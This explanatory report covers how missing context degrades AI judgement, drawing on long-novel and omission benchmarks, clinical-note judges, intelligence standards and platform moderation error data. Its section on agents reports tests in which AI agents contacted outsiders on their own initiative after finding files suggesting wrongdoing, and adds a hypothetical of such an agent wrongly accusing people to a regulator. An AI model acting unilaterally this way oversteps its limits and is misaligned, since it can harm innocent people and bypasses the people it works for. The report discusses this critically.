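An obvious way to supply missing context is to give the system the whole record: every message in the chat, every post from the account, every report in the file. Adding one parent comment barely helped most of the models in the experiments above, but one comment is usually a small part of the story. For the whole record to help more, a model must connect facts that may be hundreds of pages apart. It must also detect gaps in the record, since a file that looks complete may still lack an important fact.

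Researchers test these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. Many benchmarks use fiction because real case files are private and often nobody knows the full truth behind them. In a novel, everything true of the story is on the page or follows from it, so anyone who has read the book can check an answer. The drawback is that case files, unlike novels, are seldom complete.

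### True and false claims about new novels

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduced NoCha, a benchmark of 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books. People who had read the novels wrote the pairs, each with one true claim and one false one. Nearly all the books came out in 2023 or 2024, so models were unlikely to know the plots from training. A model received the full text of a book and one claim at a time, and scored only if it judged both claims in a pair correctly. Random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right. A model that called every claim true would score zero, even though half its answers would be correct.

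One pair of claims on the NoCha website concerns the novel *The Tainted Cup*. In the true claim, the character Nusis, despite her skills, can't work out what type of portal a certain key opens; in the false claim, she can. She can't because the "key" is really a cure for a poison and opens no portal.

GPT-4o, the best model tested in 2024, got 55.8% of the pairs right, and every openly available model did worse than guessing. Human readers agreed with the reference label on 148 of 152 single claims, or 97.4%, which is not quite comparable with a score on pairs. If those claims formed 76 pairs and the four disagreements fell in different pairs, the readers got about 95% of pairs right, still far more than GPT-4o.

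The difficulty came from more than the length of the books. A version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% on a standard test of finding one planted sentence in a long text, but GPT-4 Turbo scored 40.2% on NoCha. Models averaged 59.8% on pairs of claims that one or two sentences could settle and 41.6% on pairs that required reasoning over the whole book. Models also gave wrong explanations for some claims they had judged correctly, so a right answer didn't prove that a model had followed the story.

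These scores are out of date, but one part of the experiment is directly relevant to how much context to supply. Karpinska and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with only the excerpts that a keyword search ranked as most relevant to each claim. On the pairs that all the leading models attempted, the share it got right rose from 28.9% with five excerpts to 46.5% with 25, 51.0% with 50 and 58.2% with the whole book.

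### Whole books and selected passages

Reading the whole record is slow and expensive, so many systems search it first and give the model only the passages they find. This is called retrieval. It adds another way to lose context, because the search can miss the passage that matters.

*SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 1,124 questions about 103 novels. The English books averaged more than 250,000 tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). A language model wrote the questions using each book's Wikipedia or Baidu Baike page, which the tested models didn't receive. The researchers dropped any question that one of four leading models could answer without the book. In a manual check of 100 questions, 95 were fully correct, so even a perfect reader would probably score a little below 100%.

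| Model | One search, three passages | Up to eight searches | Whole novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 47.1% | 53.6% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |

With a single search, strong and weak models scored about the same because they all worked from the same three passages. On two-thirds of the questions, either every model was right or every model was wrong. Scores diverged when the models were given the whole novel. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained almost 30 points, and its accuracy stayed steady as the books got longer, while the other three models' accuracy declined. GPT-4.1-mini gained almost nothing because it didn't use the facts it now had.

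*Narrative World Model* (2026) reports results for newer models on 176 questions about long fiction. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all of them correctly when it received the chapter with the answer, but only 17.6% when an ordinary search chose the passages. Its perfect score is partly due to its role in adjudicating the benchmark. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no such role, scored 99.4% and 17.6% in the same two conditions. The paper's own graph-based search, designed for stories, raised Opus's score to 89.8%.

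For current models, finding the right part of the record can be much harder than understanding it. A moderation system that searches an account's history for text resembling a flagged threat will probably return other violent-sounding lines. It could easily miss a friend's question about losing to the same four players, which explains the threat but shares hardly any words with it. Supplying the whole record avoids this problem if the model can use a record that long. A test in which one chapter provides the needed context is also easier than working with many real files, where the meaning may depend on a dozen small facts.

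### Contradictions planted in a story

A question shows the model what to look for, but someone reading a case file usually has to notice unprompted that two reports can't both be true.

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested this with continuity errors. A famous one is Dr Watson's war wound, which is in his shoulder in one Sherlock Holmes story and in his leg in another. Formally, let 𝓕 be the set of statements in a story f. A statement φₑ is a continuity error if the rest of the story implies that it is false:

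$$\mathrm{isTrue}(f,\ \mathcal{F}\setminus\{\varphi_e\})\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{isTrue}(f,\ \neg\varphi_e)$$

A broader version of the definition also lets the reader use common knowledge that the story never states.

To plant an error, a language model divides a story into three acts, picks a moderately important fact from the first act and rewrites the story as if that fact were false. The flawed version combines the original first act with the rewritten second and third acts. At least three people checked each result, and the researchers kept it only if most agreed that the contradiction was real. The benchmark, FlawedFictions, has 207 flawed stories and 207 unaltered ones, averaging 731 words.

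Nine English undergraduates judged 50 of the stories and were right 76% of the time. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched them. Guessing would score 50%. On longer stories, averaging about 2,700 words, Sonnet scored 56% and the best model on that set, OpenAI's o1, scored 61%. These models are old now. Researchers have also started to train models on the task, as in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), so a high score today could partly reflect that training.

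The mistakes are more informative than the scores. Models flagged a character who was only pretending to be nice, or treated magic in a fairy tale as a logical error. In one story a character vows not to "try any suit more than once" and then tries on several suits, which Sonnet called a contradiction. In each case the model had the context and misused it. People rarely made this kind of error, so they raised fewer false alarms than the best models. They mostly overlooked details, so they missed more of the planted errors.

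Ahuja and colleagues also tried a simple program that compared sentences two at a time, without the rest of the story. It almost never found the real error, because two sentences can seem to conflict when the story between them explains the difference. A threat-monitoring system that compares isolated reports could make the same mistake if a suspect lives in Leeds in one report and York in another, and the report of the move is missing.

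Later work suggests that models can beat hurried people at finding contradictions in stories. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted 1,000 contradictions in 200 stories. A checker based on OpenAI's o4-mini raised 622 flags, 550 of them correct, for a precision of 88% and a recall of 55%. Two professional web novelists found either 13.9% or 17.1% of the contradictions (the paper gives both figures). But they finished all 200 stories in two days for a dollar a story, so their results reflect rushed reading and are weak evidence of what careful readers can do.

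The checker's precision also depends on the stories containing many errors. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), an automatic judge examined 36 stories with no planted errors. People confirmed only five types of error across all the stories. The judge found four of the five and raised four false alarms, so half its flags were wrong. These counts are tiny and the stories differ from those in the planted test, but precision should fall when real errors are rarer, because false alarms then make up a larger share of the flags.

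### Noticing that a line is missing

A contradiction at least leaves two pieces of text to compare. An omission leaves nothing, and models have found that surprisingly hard.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy missing about a tenth of its lines, and asked them to list the missing lines, which an ordinary file-comparison program does easily. The 4,302 documents were poems, number sequences and code changes from the software site GitHub. In one sequence, 117, 121, 125, 129 became 117, 125, 129, so the right answer was 121.

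The researchers counted a line as found only if the model reproduced it exactly. They scored each model with F1, which combines precision and recall, because a model could achieve perfect recall by copying out the whole document. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, averaging 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 69.6%. Both scored about 95% on number sequences, but no model exceeded 40% on the code changes.

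When Fu and colleagues inserted text from Harry Potter into poems, three models found nearly all of it, with F1 scores of about 99.5%. The same models did far worse at finding lines that had been removed, and worse still when fewer lines were missing. This suggests that models may struggle to notice when a file lacks one crucial message.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each part of a text to the others, because a deleted line leaves nothing for attention to pick out. Putting a visible marker wherever a line had been deleted improved scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation. But the marker also makes the task easier by showing where the gaps are, so the experiment doesn't prove the explanation. In a real file, only someone who already knew about a gap could mark it.

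### Missing facts in clinical notes

Newer evidence comes from medicine, where an AI scribe turns a recorded consultation into a clinical note. A second model, called a judge, often checks the note against the transcript. This check is closer to reviewing a case file than to finding the missing lines of a poem. A note should leave out most of the conversation, so the judge must decide whether an absent fact was important.

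Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested such judges with deliberately damaged notes. They considered using clinicians' notes as the reference, but all 98 they audited had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript. So they built lists of facts from the transcripts, corrected the notes to match, and removed a fact from some notes and added or altered one in others.

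In their main comparison, a judge rated a damaged note and the intact version of the same note, and the researchers measured how often the damaged note was rated lower, counting ties as half. Random guessing would get 0.50. Eight versions of a judge built on an OpenAI GPT model got between 0.79 and 0.94 when the damage was an addition or alteration, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. Two of the versions, rerun with a Gemini model, showed the same gap.

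A working system never sees the intact twin, so the more practical measure is how often a judge flags a single note.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Intact notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no question about accuracy and completeness | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| A score out of 10, combined over eight runs | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the transcript's facts, then check each in a separate step | 24.6% | 2.7% |
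| List and check the facts in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Asking whether a note was complete made the judge flag more of everything. Rewording the question or taking more votes didn't help much either. Replacing the open question with a fact-by-fact check did help. The model first listed what the patient had said and what the doctor had found, then looked for each fact in the note, but it still missed most of the omissions. Both methods usually failed when a removed fact was still mentioned elsewhere in the note, for example when the examination section had lost a finding that the diagnosis still relied on.

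The advantage of listing facts may be smaller than it appears in the table. Fox and colleagues ran the ordinary judges without extended reasoning, to keep costs realistic, and set the flagging rules for the fact-listing methods after seeing results. With an ordinary prompt, the Gemini model, which did reason before answering, flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and 0.9% to 3.6% of the intact ones, which is close to the separate-step method's results. The researchers also run one of the tested judges in their own production system, so an independent repeat would be useful.

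People miss omissions too. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians noticed a quarter to a third of the errors planted in draft messages to patients. But the physicians noticed omissions about as often as false statements, so they didn't share the models' particular weakness at spotting omissions.

In all these tests the model had a complete text to compare with, either the original poem or the transcript. A moderation system that receives only half a conversation has no complete version, so it would have to infer from that half that the rest is missing. None of these tests measures that ability, and there is little reason to expect models to be better at it.

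### Why a gap matters more for a recommendation

A recall question is about a specific fact. If the file doesn't contain that fact, a careful model can say so, and somebody can check a careless model's answer. A request for a recommendation doesn't specify which facts the model needs. Suppose two friends are chatting about a game, but the exported chat contains only a few messages from one of them, including "Tomorrow I'm going to kill every one of them." A model could answer every question about that file correctly and still recommend calling the police, because nothing in the file would prompt anyone to ask about a game.

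The model may also fill the gap with something plausible. Fox and colleagues audited three commercial scribes and found that two had recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, where no such examination was possible. The software had presented what the patient reported as a doctor's observation, and a later reader might treat it as fact. In a threat file, the equivalent would be turning "his neighbour thinks he owns a gun" into "he owns a gun".

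Models can also create new gaps when they summarise. Ahuja and colleagues had several models shorten fairy tales to about 1,000 words. In one tale, a dragon falls into a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon chases the prince while still asleep. An automatic detector found continuity errors in 31% of the original tales and in 45% of the summaries by the best model, GPT-4o. These rates are rough because the detector was unreliable, particularly on longer stories. A reader can notice the error in the dragon summary, but a summary of somebody's chat history could leave out the sentence that showed a threat was a joke and still be coherent.

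Accuracy scores can reward models for guessing when they lack evidence. Du and colleagues let models mark a question as unanswerable from the three passages they were given. Models that answered anyway were often wrong, but they tended to score higher overall because some of their guesses were lucky. When the same models could keep searching, those that guessed too readily tended to do worse, apparently because they stopped searching too early. These are correlations across a small set of models, but they suggest that an organisation choosing a system should measure how often it flags insufficient evidence as well as how often it is right.

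Gaps in real records aren't random. In Menini and colleagues' Twitter data, the gaps affected abusive tweets more than others, so the cases that most need context may be the most likely to have lost it.

### Standards for intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies have dealt with incomplete files for much longer than AI companies have. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis in the US agencies, analysts should be objective, stay independent of political considerations, and make their claims traceable to sources. They should also describe how good the sources are, express uncertainty, and separate facts from assumptions and judgements, which requires them to show where evidence is missing.

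The standards are relevant to automated recommendations because the agencies are interested in AI. Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) notes that the FBI uses AI to help evaluate tips. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) describes a memory module designed to help a language model connect seemingly unrelated people and events across large dossiers. Several leading models could then read only about 128,000 tokens at once, so an external memory was a natural solution. Current models can read much more, so the quality of their analysis is now a more pressing concern than how much they can read.

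John Borek and Seth Marcotte rated Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on the official scale for these standards and compared the ratings with those of human analysts. The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) summarises the findings. The models struggled to describe the quality and credibility of sources, to express uncertainty, and to distinguish facts from assumptions and judgements. They did best at considering alternatives, explaining why a finding mattered, and arguing clearly and logically. The summary supports this pattern of strengths and weaknesses, but it omits the ratings, sample size, model versions and human analysts' results, so it doesn't show how large the differences are or whether people do better.

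The pattern is awkward when files are incomplete. If a report rests on a single anonymous tip, a good description of the source would warn the reader, while a clear, logical argument would make the conclusion more convincing without adding any evidence. Analysts may give a fluent assessment too much weight, especially when short of time, and colleagues who repeat it may make it look better supported than it is. These effects are plausible, but the ratings don't measure them.

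In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence office asked how anyone could verify that a model's summaries are objective and traceable to their sources. Traceability is easier to check, since a reviewer can follow a citation back to the report. But a summary can cite every sentence correctly and still leave out the one report that contradicts it, and the reviewer can find that omission only by reading the reports the summary didn't use.

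### Agents that act on an incomplete file

Agents are models that can act as well as answer, for example by sending emails or changing files. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety document released with the model in May 2025, Anthropic described tests in which agents found files suggesting serious wrongdoing. When their instructions encouraged initiative, the agents sometimes contacted outsiders. Anthropic warned that such action could misfire if the agent had incomplete or misleading information.

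The test scenarios were artificial, so they don't show how often an agent would do this in ordinary work. But an agent might find emails showing that a company shipped a medical device after it failed a safety test, in a folder that lacks a later email saying the test equipment was faulty and the device passed a second test. The agent could understand every email it has, cite each one accurately, and still accuse innocent people.

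This is a harder problem than a classifier's false alarms, because the agent chooses what to do as well as what to recommend. A colleague who remembers the second test can correct a draft report, but if the agent has already written to a regulator, the correction comes after the accusation. Contacting an outsider should therefore require stronger evidence than asking a colleague.

Telling the agent to consider whether anything is missing may not be enough, because a similar instruction did little to help the judges of clinical notes. A more promising instruction would be to list the facts that would make the conduct innocent and look for each one, though nobody in these studies tested this on agents. In the example, the list would include a second test. If the agent can't find a record of one, it still won't know whether the test never happened or the email is somewhere else, but it will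 have a specific question to ask a person.

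## What platform records show about moderation errors

In most of the tests above, the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the error or deleted the line themselves. Nobody knows the right answer for everything people post on Facebook or TikTok, so the evidence about real moderation comes from user appeals, the error rates that companies publish, leaks and insiders' accounts, and the decisions of the Oversight Board, an independent body of 21 human rights experts that reviews how Meta enforces its rules. Unlike the experiments, these records cover real posts and real consequences, but each leaves out many errors.

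### Appeals find some of the false alarms

When a platform restores a post after an appeal, it is admitting a false alarm. The share of appeals that succeed overstates the platform's error rate, because people who feel wronged are more likely to appeal than people who knew they were breaking a rule. Counting successful appeals also misses some mistakes, since not every wronged user appeals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, for an error rate of 10%. If 40 of the 100 wronged users appeal, along with 60 of the other 900, and the platform judges every appeal correctly, 40% of the appeals succeed, but they uncover only 40 of the 100 mistakes.

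Appeals show how often users say that a moderator misunderstood their post. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, published in September 2024, reports that Meta received more than seven million appeals in February 2024 against removals under its hate speech rules. At the Board's suggestion, Meta had let users explain what a post was for, and eight in ten of those appealing did so. Of those who did, one in three said the post was a joke, about 1.9 million in a month, and one in five said they were raising awareness. Some people would call a post a joke whatever they had meant by it, so these figures can't be used as a count of errors.

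A failed appeal doesn't prove that the removal was right. Early in the Israel-Gaza conflict in 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the thresholds at which its classifiers removed content from the region. As the theory predicts, the classifiers missed fewer violations but removed a great deal of harmless material. One removed post contained video of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital. The user appealed, and Meta's system rejected the appeal automatically based on a classifier score, just as it had removed the post. No person looked at it until the case reached the Oversight Board. An appeal decided by the same kind of system from the same input is unlikely to add the missing context.

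Other mistakes never produce an appeal because the user doesn't know about them. For example, platforms can demote a post, so that fewer people see it, without telling its author. Harmful posts that moderation misses are also largely absent from ordinary appeals, because the people who posted them have no reason to complain.

The EU has a partial remedy for this. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body that settles disputes between users and six large platforms, also accepts complaints about content that a platform has left up (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Euronews reported that it received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 (Davies, 2026). That is a tiny sample of moderation decisions, since TikTok alone removed about 112 million items in the EU in half of that year. The Centre also records a missed harmful post only if someone sees it, recognises it as harmful and knows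 that the Centre exists.

### The breast cancer image

The Oversight Board's cases help show how a particular error happened, which aggregate figures almost never do. The Board chooses cases it considers emblematic, so they can't be used to estimate how often errors happen.

One of the Oversight Board's earliest cases concerned a picture that someone in Brazil posted on Instagram for "Pink October", a breast cancer awareness campaign. The picture was pink and contained eight photographs of symptoms, with descriptions such as "ripples" and "wounds". Five showed uncovered female nipples. A classifier trained to identify nudity in photos detected the picture, and Meta's system removed it.

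The classifier correctly recognised nipples in the picture. Meta's rules generally prohibit showing them but allow it for educational or medical purposes, including breast cancer awareness, so the right decision depended on the picture's purpose. The words "Breast Cancer" appeared at the top in Portuguese, which counts as an unused fact under the test set out earlier.

A better nudity detector would have made the same mistake, perhaps with more confidence. The Board instead advised Meta to improve how its systems handle text on images. In July 2021, Meta changed Instagram's systems to look for signs of breast cancer content, including text. Over 30 days in early 2023, these changes contributed to human reviewers receiving an additional 2,500 items that the system would previously have removed.

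This is a deferral rule, in which the software only has to recognize that a picture might be medical and a person decides the rest. The Board doesn't report how many of the 2,500 items turned out to be harmless, so the figure shows how often Meta used the rule but not how many mistakes the rule prevented. The figure does suggest that the Brazilian post was far from unique.

### The cartoon in the matching bank

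The second case began with a person's mistake. Meta keeps Media Matching Service banks, which are collections of images and videos that its reviewers have already judged. When somebody uploads a matching image, the system applies the rule for that bank without another human review. This makes sense for material such as a known video of abuse, where each new copy is as harmful as the last and reviewers shouldn't have to watch it again.

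A reviewer wrongly added a cartoon of police violence in Colombia to one of these banks, and the system then removed the cartoon when other people posted it. The Board found that 215 users appealed and that 98% of them succeeded. Meta took the cartoon out of the bank only after one of the cases came to the Board, which said that such a high rate of successful appeals should have triggered a review.

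An ordinary mistake by a reviewer removes one post, but a mistake in a bank applies to every later copy of the image, so the damage grows with the image's popularity. The matching step uses only the image, even though Meta also has the caption. It would therefore give the same result for a user who posts the cartoon to protest against the police, one who discusses the cartoonist's technique, and one who asks whether the cartoon is fair.

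The opposite error is also possible, because a caption can make a harmless image harmful. Some of the banks hold content that reviewers have judged not to violate the rules. If someone reposts an image from one of these banks with a caption that turns it into a threat, the system may miss it. The Board gives no example of this error, so the possibility is inferred from the system's design.

The 98% success rate is more reliable than most appeal figures. People who appeal usually have different posts from people who don't, so their success rate can't be applied to everyone else. Here everyone had posted the same cartoon, so if it was acceptable in some 210 posts, it was probably acceptable in nearly all the others. The figure of 215 covers only the users who appealed, so it doesn't show how many other posts there were.

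Meta repeatedly received the information it needed to correct the mistake. Each successful appeal restored one post, but apparently nothing connected these results to the bank entry that was causing the removals. Counting successful appeals by image would have exposed the problem quickly, without requiring any better understanding of cartoons.

### Harmful posts that stayed up

The Board has also reviewed misses, and missing context explains some of them better than others.

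One Facebook post showed a striped curtain in the blue, pink and white of the transgender flag, with Polish text referring to "curtains that hang themselves" and to "spring cleaning". Taken literally, the text is an odd remark about housekeeping, but combined with the colours it encourages transgender people to kill themselves and welcomes their deaths. The user's bio also admitted to being transphobic. Meta left the post up. The Oversight Board overturned that decision and blamed Meta's enforcement of its policy, not the policy itself.

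Most of what a reader needed was in the post, so Meta's systems mainly failed to use it. The account's bio is different, because a system that scores single posts may never receive it. If Meta's system didn't, it lacked useful context. The bio makes the innocent reading of the curtain much less likely, though a bio alone can't show that any particular post is hateful.

In July 2024 the Board decided two cases about sexual images, made or altered with AI, that resembled public figures, one American and one Indian. Meta had removed the American image but didn't remove the Indian one until the Board selected the case. Meta had also put the American image in a matching bank to catch further copies, but hadn't done this with the Indian image. Meta said it had relied on media reports, which existed only in the American case.

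The missing fact here was consent, which nobody can see in a picture. Press coverage can be evidence that a famous person didn't consent, but it will hardly ever exist for a schoolgirl whose classmates made the image. The Board therefore proposed that signs of AI generation in a sexual image should count on their own as a signal that the person hadn't consented. The platform can often detect those signs, but it rarely knows whether the person consented. This approach will produce some false alarms, for example when people publish altered images of themselves, but the alternative requires victims to search for every copy and report it.

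In a more recent case, a Facebook post combined a digitally created image of a Jewish man laughing with the devil and a caption accusing Jewish people of blackmailing politicians. In *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* (2026), Meta acknowledges that it left the post up on initial review and removed it for hateful conduct once the Board raised the case. The Board decided the case in June 2026. Missing context is an unlikely cause of the initial error, because the hostility was plain in both the caption and the picture.

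### Meta's estimate of one wrong removal in ten

Measuring how often removals are wrong requires checking a sample of all removals, including those that nobody appealed. Meta now publishes such an estimate. Its *Precision* (2025) explains that people sample the content Meta acted on, label each item as violating or not violating its policies, and calculate the violating share. Sometimes two people label an item and a third settles any disagreement. The measure covers most enforcement on Facebook and Instagram, combining decisions by software and people.

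Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) contained the first results. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta put more emphasis on having wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Both figures are true, but the second, like accuracy, can look good when nearly everything is harmless, even if many removals are mistakes.

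Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. If these are quarterly totals, together they come to over half a million a day. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026.

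Meta doesn't publish these errors by cause, so the number that came from missing context is unknown. Its published error rate also covers only mistakes in applying the rules, which excludes some of the most relevant cases, where the mistake is built into the rule itself. In another Board case, Meta removed a comment in which a supporter of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny called another user a "cowardly bot", because "cowardly" was a negative claim about someone's character. The Board accepted that the removal might fit a strict application of the rule, but overturned it because Meta hadn't considered the wider context. A person labelling the comment against Meta's policies could well have marked the removal as correct.

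After that case, Meta began warning people who were about to publish something its system considered a possible violation. Over 12 weeks in 2023, more than 100 million pieces of content triggered a warning. When someone rewrites a harmless joke after such a warning, neither record includes this small false alarm, because there was no removal to sample or appeal.

The labellers may lack context too. Two labellers who see a post without its thread can agree on the wrong answer, and a third won't catch the mistake, because the tiebreaker reviews a post only when the first two disagree.

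Precision doesn't measure misses, because it covers only content that Meta acted on. The closest measure Meta publishes is prevalence, an estimate of how common violating content is on its platforms after enforcement. The prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta credits to language models closing gaps in enforcement. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to world events. As that explanation implies, prevalence can rise because people post more harmful material, even if the system catches the same share of it.

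Measured prevalence can also change when the labelling does. Meta attributed several increases in late 2025 largely to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. It added in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that its next reports would reflect the use of AI in measuring prevalence. So part of the later fall in the measured prevalence of nudity could come from a change in measurement, although Meta's explanation for the fall may well be right.

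### Errors with no missing context

Some of the mistakes in these figures were not caused by a lack of context. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug very briefly more than doubled Meta's count of false positives.

Discord had a longer and stranger episode. Between May and July 2026, a fault in its AI moderation led it to ban more than 8,000 accounts wrongly, according to the OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users*. The system had flagged harmless pictures, such as spreadsheets and chessboards, apparently because it confused images of grids with illegal content. The bans took effect without human review. Discord has since fixed the fault and started to restore the accounts. (The OECD's summary is itself AI-generated and doesn't represent the organisation's official view, so the details deserve some caution.)

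As with the crisp packet in Baltimore, the system misrecognised its input rather than lacking context. With the breast cancer image, by contrast, the classifier correctly identified what was in the photographs, but Meta's system still made the wrong decision.

The distinction affects which remedy works. Giving Discord's system the whole conversation might have helped some of the users, if the chat was obviously about chess, but it would have been an inefficient way to work around a broken image detector. Human reviewers would have caught these errors easily because anyone can recognise a chessboard. Human review alone doesn't solve the problem of missing context, because a reviewer shown only the words "Tomorrow I'm going to kill every one of them" has no more context than the machine.

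An organisation that tests its review process on mistakes like Discord's could conclude that its reviewers are excellent when the test has shown only that they can recognise chessboards.

### What the EU makes platforms publish

Meta chose what to include in its precision figure, but the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report on the accuracy of their automated moderation. According to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), platforms must give indicators of accuracy and the possible rate of error, and the largest must break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. A further regulation specifies accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content, along with the method used to calculate them.

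The breakdown by language is valuable because an overall figure can hide very low precision in one language. On a hypothetical platform, 95% of removals are in languages where precision is 95%, and the other 5% are in a language where half the removals are wrong. Overall precision is still about 93%. Such a gap is plausible, since the Brennan Center for Justice told the Oversight Board that Meta's automated tools repeatedly fail to account for context, particularly outside English. The Board warns companies against relying on combined tests in which English dominates. Meta's 91% and 92% are global averages, so they don't show how precision varies by language. The official languages of the EU also leave out many that people in Europe use every day, including Arabic.

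Recall is the most interesting of the three measures because it concerns misses, but it is also the hardest to estimate. A sample of removed posts contains no misses, so a platform must also check posts it left up. If one in 1,000 of those is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about ten harmful posts. A platform could concentrate on posts users have reported, but it would then overlook harmful posts that nobody reports, such as a threat in a private group of sympathisers.

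TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok reported that automated systems removed 93.8% of them without prior human review, and that 97.6% of those decisions were later confirmed as accurate. If that accuracy rate applies to every automated removal, about 2.5 million were wrong.

| Platform and period | Published figure | What the figure covers |
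|---|---|---|
| Facebook, third quarter of 2025 | more than 90% | Removals worldwide that broke Meta's rules |
| Instagram, third quarter of 2025 | more than 87% | The same |
| Facebook, end of June 2026 | around 91% | The same |
| Instagram, end of June 2026 | around 92% | The same |
| TikTok, second half of 2025 | 97.6% | Automated removals in the EU later confirmed as accurate |

TikTok's figure covers automated decisions in Europe, while Meta's covers decisions by people and software worldwide, under different rules. The two figures therefore don't establish that TikTok makes a quarter as many errors as Facebook. How to interpret the 97.6% figure also depends on what "confirmed" means. If people rechecked a random sample, it is an estimate of precision. If "confirmed" includes every removal that nobody successfully appealed, mistaken removals are counted as correct whenever the user didn't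 appeal.

Even one company's numbers can be hard to compare over time. TikTok (2025) reported about 27.8 million removals under its Community Guidelines for the first half of 2025. The total for the next six months was 112 million, but it also covers advertisements, shop listings and, for the first time, comments. Spam comments may be much easier to judge than videos, and if so, including them would raise the accuracy figure even if the system had not improved. For the first half of 2026, Shopifreaks (2026) reports about 104 million removals, 94.1% of them automated, and says that TikTok's moderation staff for the EU had fallen by 41% since October 2024.

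The EU has tried to make platforms' transparency reports more comparable by imposing common templates, starting with the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the first batch from eight large social media platforms and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all of them. Some of the numbers are implausible. For example, YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. If a platform's user counts are unreliable, its counts of moderation errors may be too.

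Trujillo and colleagues compared the reports with a public EU database, to which platforms must send an explanation of each moderation decision. The eight platforms submitted 630 million of these in six months. Researchers can't use them to check the companies' error rates, because the entries contain only descriptive data, such as the grounds for a decision, and can't be linked directly to particular posts or users. This protects people's privacy, but it also means that nobody outside the company can read the post and its thread to judge whether the platform was right. Earlier studies also found that Facebook, Instagram and X reported heavy use of fully automated moderation while their entries in the database described the decisions as not fully automated.

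### Meta's replacement of human reviewers

The quality of these records matters more now because Meta is replacing much of its human review with language models. In March 2026 it announced that it would rely less on outside companies that supply moderators (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises a Financial Times report that language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review by June. Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

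The change should save Meta billions of dollars a year, but the company says its reason is quality, not cost. It says in tests since March, its models have made 13% fewer errors than people when enforcing its policies and caught 10% more real violations. Older classifiers handled satire and changing slang poorly, and the newer models are supposed to handle nuance better and cover more languages. Mediafax's *Cine va decide ce este permis pe Facebook și Instagram*, a Romanian news report on the March announcement, puts the coverage at 98% of the languages people use online, compared with about 80 languages before.

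A summary on daily.dev reports that in early tests on adult sexual solicitation, Meta's AI systems found twice as many violations as human review teams and reduced the error rate by more than 60%. The later figures of 13% and 10% cover enforcement more broadly, so they are probably a better guide to what ordinary users will experience. Solicitation may be an unusually easy case, since many offers resemble one another.

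An insider told the Financial Times that the models still remove harmless content or quietly reduce its reach, and that there isn't enough oversight for such a fast rollout. This doesn't contradict Meta's claims, because even if errors fell by 13% across all of Meta's enforcement, about 46 million of the 52.7 million false positives in Nightingale's figures would remain. Both sides have a stake in this, since Meta wants to justify the savings and its staff are watching colleagues and contractors lose their jobs.

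The published precision figures mildly support Meta. They were no lower in mid-2026 than in the third quarter of 2025, and Instagram's appears to have risen by several points, while the models were taking over much of the work. If the models had been dramatically worse than people, precision should have fallen by then. But the figures come from Meta, are rounded, and combine every kind of content, so a serious decline in one language or one type of joke could easily go unnoticed.

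The meaning of the 13% is also unclear because it depends on Meta's reference labels. The models were trained on past decisions by human reviewers, many of whom had to judge posts quickly and with little context. A model can reproduce such decisions more consistently than a tired person and still repeat the reviewers' systematic errors. Outperforming reviewers who saw only the post also does not show how the model would compare with reviewers who had read the conversation.

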